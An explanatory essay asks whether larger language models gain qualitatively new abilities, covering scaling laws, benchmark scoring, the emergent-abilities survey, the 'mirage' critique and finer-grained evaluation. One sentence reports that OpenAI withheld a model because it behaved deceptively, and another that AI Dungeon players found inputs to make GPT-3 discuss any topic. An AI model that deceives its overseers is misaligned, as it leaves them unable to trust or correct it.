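# Do chatbots gain qualitatively new abilities on hard tasks as generative models and their public use grow?

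## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a given passage. Over the past several years, companies have made these models larger, trained them for longer and made them available to far more people, and the models have improved at most of what researchers measure. Researchers disagree about the kind of improvement. Some think that as models grow, they occasionally gain abilities that smaller models lacked entirely. Others think the improvement is steady and looks sudden only because of how people test for it.

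The USA Mathematical Olympiad shows why the question is hard to settle just by looking at scores. Contestants have nine hours to write full proofs for six problems. In March 2025 Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave that year's problems to leading models within hours of the problems' release and had human experts mark the proofs. No model scored above 30 percent, and most scored below 5, although the best of them already rivalled top human competitors on contests that ask only for a final number. A year later MathArena, the evaluation platform at ETH Zurich behind the 2025 test, ran the 2026 olympiad. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.24 percent, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). The comparison is imperfect because the problems were new and three AI models marked the proofs instead of people. Other leading models also did much worse than GPT-5.4, with Gemini 3.1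 Pro scoring 74.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 47. Still, only an extraordinarily lenient jury could produce a gap of that size without any real improvement in the models.

Did the models gain new abilities that year, or did they get better at what they could already do? Answering this requires knowing where a chatbot's abilities could come from.

### How companies build a chatbot

Engineers first split text into tokens, units of roughly a word or part of a word, and give each a number. The model works only on those numbers. Late in 2024, most models answered two instead of three when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) attributes the error to tokens, because the model receives a number for the word and has no letters to count. *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on this kind of task, treats that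 explanation as a common conjecture and notes that how much tokens contribute to such errors remains unclear.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, of which there are billions and in the largest models possibly trillions) to make that token more probable. It repeats this across a large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model continues documents. If it is given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from.

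Later training covers all training after that. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and it begins to behave like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, the attempts are rated, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of attempt more likely. The ratings may come from people or from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

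Finally, engineers add software around the finished model, such as web search, a place to run code, and a memory of earlier conversations. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes how each of OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, gets its own remote computer for browsing websites. A product can therefore gain new abilities while the model's parameters stay the same.

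An improvement between two releases may come from pretraining, from later training or from the software, and someone who only uses the chatbot cannot tell which. In this debate, "scale" means the amount of computation and data used in training and the number of parameters in the model.

### What a scaling law covers

Developers track pretraining with the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero, but no model reaches this because real text is partly unpredictable.

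A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to scale. In its simplest form:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here C is the computation used for training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the data. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the computation multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Each further tenfold increase cuts 11 percent of what is left, with no jumps. This pattern holds when parameters and data grow in the right proportions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, attributes much of the AI investment boom of the 2020s to faith in its predictive power.

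A smoothly falling loss does not imply that abilities rise smoothly, because the loss is an average over all the tokens in the test text. Suppose that one token in every million is the answer to a difficult mathematics problem, and that a model improves from giving those answers a probability of 1 percent to giving them 99 percent. The loss on each such token drops by about 4.6, but the average loss drops by only 0.0000046, which is too little to notice on the curve. The loss could also fall visibly because the model got better at punctuation and football reports, with no change in its mathematics.

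The law describes how well a model predicts text like its training data, whereas people want a system that can perform tasks. Kearns recounts that Deep Ganguli and colleagues described this mismatch in 2022 as one between predictability and surprise. A developer can forecast a large model's loss from much smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and still be unsure what the finished model will be able to do.

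### How researchers test for an ability

Researchers usually measure a model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) turned the strawberry puzzle into a benchmark by drawing 500 words at random and asking several models four kinds of question about them, including how often a given letter occurs and how many distinct letters the word contains (eight for "strawberry").

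Evaluators then have to decide what counts as success. Exact match, the strictest common rule, gives credit only if every part of the answer is right. If the problem is 17 × 24, an answer of 407 gets no credit, even though only one digit is wrong. Pass@k, a more forgiving measure, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k, which is 65 percent when *p* is 10 percent and k is ten. The same model can therefore look weak when scored by exact match on a single attempt and respectable when scored by pass@k. Pass@k is the more relevant measure only if someone can pick out the correct attempt.

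A model's performance also depends on how the prompt is written. *LLM The Genius Paradox* used "zero-shot" prompts, which contain no solved examples. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples before the question, and the model picks up the pattern from them without any change to its parameters. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, either because the prompt asks for it or because later training taught it to. Elicitation means using methods like these to get a model to show an ability it already has.

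*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* suggests asking a chatbot to list the letters of "strawberry" in order, then asking how many r's are in the list. With this workaround, GPT-4o, which was prone to miscounting the r's, correctly answered three. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it responds, answered three without the workaround, after about 22 seconds. Anyone who tested both models without it would have recorded a new ability in o1-preview, even though GPT-4o could already do most of what the task required but did not tend to spell the word out first.

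Whether later models can count letters is not entirely clear. By November 2025 leading models answered the original question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) collects screenshots in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 or Gemini still failed on slight variants, such as a misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r. It presents other screenshots as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. Hand-picked screenshots are weak evidence of how often a model fails, but these illustrate a problem that Kearns documents for benchmarks in general: a model may have seen the test questions in training, and seemingly meaningless changes, such as a paraphrase or a new name in an arithmetic problem, can change its score drastically. A benchmark score is therefore only evidence of an ability. The olympiad results are stronger evidence in this respect,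 because in both years the models faced problems that had only just been released.

### Two kinds of growth

"Growth" in this debate can mean growth of the models or growth of their public use, and the two run on different clocks.

The computation behind language models has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, according to Kearns, who draws on data from the research institute Epoch AI. Before that, a tenfold increase took about five years. The Transformer, the network design that practically all language models now use, appeared in 2017.

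The best-known data series on public use is OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, put it at 100 million for 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025); the count was 500 million in March 2025. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) cited "our collective 1.2B weekly users" without naming ChatGPT, but Altman said on stage that day that the figure was for ChatGPT, according to Engadget's live log, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Mediasat reported that in December OpenAI was still giving a figure of more than 1.2 billion, including over 100 million paying customers.

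That is a twelvefold rise in about three years, by the company's own count. Competitors report monthly rather than weekly users. Google, for example, claims a billion a month for its Gemini app, and TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* rightly warns against comparing that figure with ChatGPT's weekly one. User counts also don't measure how heavily people use the models. Between 2023 and October 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users grew eightfold, while the traffic that outside developers' programs sent through OpenAI's models grew twentyfold, from 300 million tokens a minute to six billion.

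Generative models and their public use can each grow without the other. Another hundred million people using ChatGPT does not change the parameters of the model they use. And a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, may never reach the public. OpenAI dropped its plan to release one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had behaved deceptively, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Engadget relayed on the day of that September event. Public use may still affect the models through money, data and users' discoveries, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

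### Four meanings of "qualitatively different"

People who say a model has a qualitatively new ability can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

They may mean that the ability was *sudden*, with performance staying near zero and then rising sharply over a small amount of growth. A sudden change can still be expected. For example, a child may wobble on a bicycle for three weeks and then one day ride to the end of the street, as her parents expected she would.

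An ability is *unforeseen* if nobody predicted it from what they knew beforehand. For example, a boy might take piano lessons for a school concert and become a composer over six years. His ability to compose is unforeseen even though it grew gradually, because nobody would have predicted it from his first lessons.

*New inside* means that the method of doing the work is new. For example, a pupil who has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve later learns how to multiply. Her marks on a test of the table stay the same, and only a question outside the table, such as 13 × 14, would show the change.

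An ability is *newly useful* when it crosses a threshold that matters to somebody. For example, if a ladder is ten centimetres too short to reach a roof, adding eleven centimetres makes it possible to mend the roof, even though nothing about the longer ladder is sudden, surprising or different in kind.

With language models, calling a change "sudden" also requires saying whether it is sudden relative to computation or to time. An ability might improve evenly with every doubling of computation and still look abrupt to the public, which gets a new model only every few months. A sharp rise during training can also look gradual to the public if it falls between two releases that are far apart.

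The olympiad result is stronger evidence under some headings than others. Two contests a year apart are too few to distinguish a jump from a steady climb. To know whether anyone foresaw the result, we would need forecasts written down before March 2026. The marks don't show whether the models came to work differently inside. The evidence for "newly useful" is much stronger, because a teacher has little use for a source of proofs that scores 5 percent but good reason to consult one that scores 95 percent.

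Four positions dominate the argument, and they depend on different senses of "qualitatively new abilities". The first is that larger models gain abilities that smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. This position originates in the 2022 survey of emergent abilities by Jason Wei and colleagues. The second is that the jumps result from the scoring, and that a measure with partial credit would show a gradual rise. The third is that pretraining has already put most of the ability in place, and later training and prompting bring it out. The fourth is that small errors accumulate over a long task until failure is nearly certain, so better short answers do not necessarily produce finished work. Critics of this last position respond that modest gains in reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

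## The case that larger models gain new abilities

The claim that larger models gain abilities that smaller ones lack concerns the growth of the models, not of their public use. Its proponents took their central idea from an essay about physics.

### More is different

Philip Anderson (1972) argued in *More Is Different* that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not enable anyone to start from those laws and work out the universe. Large collections of particles, he argued, have properties that nobody would predict by extrapolating from a few particles, and understanding those properties takes as much invention as finding the laws did. He agreed with nearly all scientists that everything in nature obeys the same few fundamental laws, but he disagreed with fellow physicists who concluded that only the people studying those laws were doing fundamental work and that everyone else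 was applying it.

His main example starts with ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The tip carries a negative charge, but the molecule has no permanent negative end, because the nitrogen slips through the base to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second and the charges average out. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate, although in theory it must. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips.

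The same laws govern all four molecules, yet it is natural to describe sugar as having a fixed shape and wrong to describe ammonia that way. The change across the series is gradual, with the flipping getting slower until it no longer matters. Anderson also described abrupt changes, such as crystal formation and the onset of superconductivity (the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials), but he noted that such transitions are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely large systems. Superconductivity is also his best example of something unforeseen, because physicists had every law they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did.

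His essay establishes that a difference of degree can become a difference in kind. He did not propose new fundamental laws at larger scales or suggest that systems get better at anything as they get bigger. He also doubted that the simple cases in physics and chemistry offer a useful parallel to complex biological and cultural ones. Only evidence about language models can show whether differences of degree become differences in kind in them.

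### Four cases from the history of AI

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, applied the idea to AI in 2022. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" only where the change is sharp. Enough uranium in one place abruptly starts a chain reaction, while people gradually specialise in trades as a population grows. Both count as emergence under his definition, so he could be right about AI even if no ability ever appeared suddenly.

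One of his four cases was cheap storage. Researchers had proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990 (in 2021 dollars), and IBM's 2.87 million training sentences would have been hard to work with much earlier. Another case was computing power. Neural networks with many layers do worse than simpler methods when data and hardware are scarce, but far better when both are plentiful. Once hardware improved, they made years of hand-built translation software obsolete. He also cited few-shot learning, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do without being explicitly trained for it. His last case was grokking, which researchers found in 2021 in networks learning certain artificial mathematics problems. After 1,000 steps, the networks got every training example right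 but failed on nearly all new ones. Around 100,000 steps they suddenly began to get new ones right, and by a million they were almost perfect.

Steinhardt dated the four changes to around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends in the field are breaking more and more often. Most researchers in the field predict progress by extending trends, but extending this one implies that their method will keep failing. He wanted researchers to give general arguments much more weight relative to data than they usually do, though he estimated that he gives data about 70 percent of the weight himself.

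Four dates are weak evidence of a trend, and Steinhardt conceded that selection and recency bias had probably skewed his list. He still expected a more careful list to support him and offered to bet on further transitions. Because recent breakthroughs are easy to remember and old ones have come to look inevitable, a list made from memory would cluster near the present even if breakthroughs came at a steady rate.

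Of these cases, only few-shot learning concerns a language model gaining an ability as it grows. Cheaper storage and computation made known methods newly useful, but in that case no individual system gained an ability by getting larger. Grokking is sudden relative to the length of training, but it happens in a single network whose size stays the same.

Because there were few cases to draw on, Steinhardt also looked to other sciences. A few ants wander and starve, for example, while a large number form a self-sustaining colony. He thought biology was the closest parallel to machine learning, because in both an optimisation process builds complicated things out of simple parts. He said the scientific examples influenced his view about as much as the historical ones. They are a reason to expect emergence somewhere, but nobody can use them to predict which ability will appear in which model.

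### What GPT-3 learned from a prompt

Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a new task well usually meant training it further on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put solved examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, a method called few-shot prompting. They tested this on eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

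The arithmetic results in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the GPT-3 paper, became the standard illustration of a new ability. The paper reports ten tests of 2,000 problems each, scored by exact match. The second-largest version of the model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and everything else less than 10 percent of the time. The largest version got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2 percent of three-digit additions and 94.2 percent of three-digit subtractions, but only 9 to 10 percent of five-digit problems.

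Models that now write olympiad proofs can easily add three-digit numbers, but in 2020 it was not obvious that a program trained to continue text could calculate at all. To check for memorisation, Brown and colleagues searched their model's training text for the three-digit problems they had tested it on. They found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one. This is some evidence that the largest version used a method rather than a memorised table. It would support the claim that larger models work in a new way internally only if the smaller versions had worked differently, which the test did not examine.

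On most tasks, though, Brown and colleagues found that performance improved fairly smoothly with size. They gave the models 100 examples in the prompt and asked them to restore words distorted in five different ways, and scores generally rose without a jump. The largest version recovered about two thirds of words that had stray punctuation between their letters, but no version could restore a word spelled backwards. The gap between performance with and without examples also often grew with size, which suggests that larger models learned better from the prompt.

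GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 but was otherwise much the same kind of model. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, participants found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its training data. Their surprise is evidence that these abilities were unforeseen, though a failed forecast would be stronger evidence.

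### Smooth on average, abrupt in particular

Most tasks improved smoothly, while arithmetic improved suddenly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any one day. Performance averaged over many tasks tends to improve along with the loss, while performance on a single task can change abruptly.

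They gave three examples. GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition was below 1 percent for every version under 6 billion parameters, then 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law, the smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the full version with 280 billion parameters scored 60 percent. Google's program-writing models barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, but the share of their programs that worked then rose from 6 to 13 percent when the size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters. The last example is much weaker than the other two, because 87 percent of the larger model's programs still failed, so it had not obviously changed in kind.

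Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that an ability can be unforeseen regardless of how performance changes with scale. People can type anything into a generative model, so its developer may not notice something it can already do until somebody asks for it. The makers of the game *AI Dungeon* adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic they liked. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, worried that predictable loss encourages companies to invest in larger models whose harmful abilities they may be unable to anticipate.

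### The survey that defined emergent abilities

The term "emergent abilities", which the debate still uses, comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who collected cases from across the literature in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They credited the general idea to Anderson and Steinhardt but applied it more narrowly. An ability qualified only if performance stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it, which is close to what Steinhardt meant by a phase transition.

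They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. This follows if one looks only at test scores, because extrapolating from scores that stay at chance predicts that larger models will also score at chance. Other measurements of the smaller models might be more informative.

Wei and colleagues measured scale mainly by training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate for a language model is

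C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOPs.

The survey covered OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a model family from Anthropic. Four of the eight few-shot tasks it plotted came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The table below shows some of the survey's cases. Its last column compares each model's training computation with that of the next smaller model in its family, based on the training figures that Wei and colleagues list.

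| Task | Smallest model well above chance | Training FLOPs | Increase over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2 times |
| The same arithmetic test | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5 times |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14 times |
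| Truthful answers to questions written to mislead GPT-3 (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 times |
| Questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 66 times |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 times |

LaMDA needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic, so the threshold for an ability varies between models. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this and expected better data and training methods to lower the thresholds. A model that crosses a threshold is also not necessarily useful. They say GPT-3 gained three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, when it got 8 percent of the sums right.

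The Word in Context test provides the best evidence that an improvement with scale was unforeseen, because researchers had published a different explanation for the earlier failure. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example. According to Wei and colleagues, Brown and colleagues suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google later trained PaLM without that change. PaLM still scored near chance at 62 billion parameters, with about as much computation as GPT-3, but scored clearly above chance at 540 billion.

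Wei and colleagues also considered whether strict scoring creates the jumps, an objection that others later developed into a rival account. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models that scored near chance, an improvement that their scores didn't show. Wei and colleagues still thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because they saw jumps on multiple-choice tests and on several measures that give partial credit.

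### Methods that help only large models

The survey also counts a way of prompting or training a model as emergent if it makes no difference, or does harm, until the model is large enough. On mathematical word problems, asking LaMDA for a chain of thought worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models trained with at least about 10^23 FLOPs. Instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. Researchers asked Anthropic's models to propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. This was better than the usual method at predicting which answers would be correct, but only in the largest model, with 52 billion parameters.

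Abilities might also go unforeseen because a laboratory that tested chain of thought on a small model would have concluded that it was useless, and might never have tried it on a large one. But not every technique needed a huge model. Training LaMDA to write out its working helped with eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters.

Some of the size thresholds fell quickly. Soon after the work on instruction tuning appeared, other researchers got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, and human raters scored it above much larger models. The size at which a technique starts to help therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model, and may be a poor guide to what a small model could do with better training.

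### How common the jumps are

A survey of emergent abilities will include many sudden jumps in performance. BIG-bench gives a better idea of how common such jumps are because it covers a wide range of tasks, whether or not they produce one. Its creators measured how smoothly performance rose with scale and called tasks on which it rose abruptly "breakthrough" tasks. Wei and colleagues made a separate classification, for which two of them sorted 210 tasks by hand. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were noisy or unrelated to model size.

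By this count, about a third of the tasks were emergent, slightly more than the share that improved smoothly. A task's subject did little to predict which group it would fall into. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, which surprised the authors because arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples of emergence. This modestly supports the word "unforeseen", since even after seeing the results they could not say what kind of task tends to improve suddenly.

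Whether an ability counts as emergent also depends on how testers set up the task. Wei and colleagues classify unscrambling words as emergent, using prompts with two examples. Brown and colleagues used 100 examples on very similar, though not identical, puzzles and saw mostly smooth improvement as models grew. The contrast suggests that some jumps might shrink if models had more help with the format.

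Size also cannot explain all 67 cases. On 42 of the tasks, a PaLM model was the first to beat chance, and PaLM differed from the earlier models in its training data and design. On 14 of those 42, PaLM with 62 billion parameters succeeded where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion had failed, even though both larger models had used more computation. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's richer mix of languages and computer code may have helped.

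They named the 45 flat tasks as candidates for future emergence. One was mathematical induction, a standard method of proof, and the 2026 olympiad results strongly suggest that today's best models would no longer be guessing at it. This fits the expectation in the survey, but it does not show that scale was responsible, because developers had also changed how they train models after pretraining. Some people at the leading companies still hold the general view that larger models gain new abilities, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI restated it in 2026.

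### A curve through three or four points

The main weakness of this evidence is the small number of models behind some of the curves. Wei and colleagues list 13 sizes of LaMDA and eight of GPT-3, but only four each of Gopher, Chinchilla and Anthropic's model, and three of PaLM. Gopher has no sizes between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so we cannot tell from the scores at those two sizes whether its performance on TruthfulQA leapt at some point between them or climbed steadily.

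GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition may have grown smoothly across a gap between the versions OpenAI trained. If the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation, accuracy follows a smooth S-shaped curve. The versions that scored 8 and 80 percent have log-odds of −2.44 and 1.39 and differ in computation by a factor of 13.6, so the line through them rises by about 3.4 for every tenfold increase. Extended down to the version with 2.7 billion parameters, the line gives an accuracy of just under 1 percent, which is consistent with what Ganguli and colleagues report. Accuracy on this curve passes 50 percent at about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, in the middle of a range where OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3. Such a curve can be drawn through any two points, so this does not prove that the ability grew smoothly, but the published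 scores do not rule it out.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled in the gaps with 77 publicly available models from 21 families. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computation, so the researchers placed each model on a scale based on its scores on standard benchmarks. They took four tasks that the emergence survey, which Hashimoto had co-written, listed as emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted S-shaped curves to the weaker models' results and used them to predict the results of the stronger ones.

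The predictions were accurate, and with more models the apparent jumps became smooth, though sometimes steep, climbs. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and the curves also held for 20 models they collected by that September, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that performance on these four tasks does not jump discontinuously, and against the claim that weaker models' results show no sign of later gains.

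Ruan and colleagues' method does not make every new ability predictable. They could often locate the steep part of a curve using only weak models, but some of those models had to score at least slightly above chance. If every existing model scores at chance on a task, there is no rise to fit. They also predicted each strong model's performance from its scores on other tests, so the model had to exist before they could make the prediction. Training computation alone gave much worse predictions across model families. Within a single family, the benchmark scale rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of computation, so a developer could use it to forecast a model that does not exist yet, provided that the next model follows the same training recipe.

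## The case that sudden jumps come from the way ability is scored

A test score can jump while the model improves slowly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains at least some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had collected. Their argument concerns the growth of models, not of public use. They scored the same model answers in different ways to see what changed. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

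Wei and colleagues and the BIG-bench team had already considered that the scoring might produce the sudden jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues expressed this idea as a simple formula and used it to make predictions that could have proved wrong.

### Why whole answers improve faster than their parts

Because the loss on a token is −ln *p*, a loss that falls smoothly as models grow means that *p*, the probability of the correct token, rises smoothly. Exact match, however, needs every token to be right. For an answer of L tokens, each right with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of a wholly right answer is

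*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^L

The table shows what this does to an answer of five tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

The number of wrong tokens, L(1 − *p*), falls linearly as *p* rises, but the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Longer answers make the climb later and steeper. With 20 tokens, the same three models would get about one in a million, 1 percent and 36 percent of answers entirely right. The formula is still smooth, and anyone who knew *p* for each model could calculate the scores in advance.

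Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. Errors often cluster, for instance when one slip in a sum makes several digits wrong, and this leaves more answers entirely right than *p*^L implies. If the five tokens were always all right or all wrong, a *p* of 0.8 would make 80 percent of answers perfect instead of 33 percent. The assumption is unnecessary if each token's probability is defined as its chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying those five probabilities gives exactly the chance of a perfect answer, and the only remaining simplification is treating them as equal.

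The formula makes GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic look less dramatic, but still large. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, its rise from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit additions means accuracy per digit rose from about 43 to 93 percent. The smaller versions that scored below 1 percent could still have gotten up to a fifth of their digits right, twice the rate of random guessing.

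On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, the answer is a single letter, so jumps come from a threshold rather than from multiplication. The model gets full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a failure into a success. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the score jumps. The Brier score is an alternative with no threshold. With two options, it is the square of the distance between 1 and the probability of the correct answer, so the same change would only move it from 0.26 to 0.24.

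### Marking the same answers again

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the four sizes of GPT-3 and its relative InstructGPT that OpenAI then offered to outside users, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When scored by exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply as the models grew. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the correct answer, and the improvement became gradual. As they had predicted, exact-match accuracy shrank by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer, while edit distance grew by a roughly constant amount.

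Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found these results less convincing. They point out that the supposedly smooth curves are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues did not test statistically how well the formula fits. They also object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair complaint about how useful the answers are, but Schaeffer and colleagues needed to measure whether the models were choosing more of the right tokens, and edit distance does that. The small number of models is a bigger problem, as it was for the original survey, because there was no version to test between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

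For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results, because the companies had not opened the models to outsiders. They checked BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring methods for sharp rises, using a score that divides the gap between a family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most five methods showed any. In a list of emergent cases that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, multiple-choice grading and exact match accounted for more than 92 percent. That share is meaningful because BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and the other scores mostly showed no jump.

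The number of jumps this search finds depends on the threshold score for counting one. According to Berti and colleagues, the threshold was 100, and they would also count many cases between 20 and 100. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, which most people would call a leap, but the case gets only 8.5 on the search's measure. A low threshold could count jumps that occur by chance, because BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about ten model families, which gives tens of thousands of combinations to search.

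LaMDA's answers were available through BIG-bench, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. They took tasks on which LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly under multiple-choice grading and applied the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the objection extends beyond arithmetic, but it is thin. Berti and colleagues count three tasks, and on one of them, a test on Swahili proverbs, they see no jump under the original score either.

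In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden new abilities in them. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. But when they counted only the images reconstructed with an error below a suitable fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. The experiment shows that scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. The arithmetic and LaMDA results are better evidence on whether scoring caused the jumps reported in language models.

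### Tests too small to register rare successes

A test of 200 questions cannot record a success rate between zero and half a percent. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.3, it will give a perfect five-token answer about once in 410 attempts, so it has a 61 percent chance of scoring zero on the whole test. A researcher may conclude from that zero that the ability is absent, and the next larger model will then seem to have acquired it suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every model in the GPT-3 family scored above chance, even by exact match.

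Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, took this idea much further. They kept the strict score but measured it far more finely, because a gentler measure such as edit distance may rise smoothly without explaining why the score people care about suddenly rises. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds, up to about 100,000 times. Unlike Pass@k, which fixes the number of attempts in advance, PassUntil estimates the success rate from the number of attempts needed. If the first success comes on attempt 4,000, the estimated rate is 1 in 4,000.

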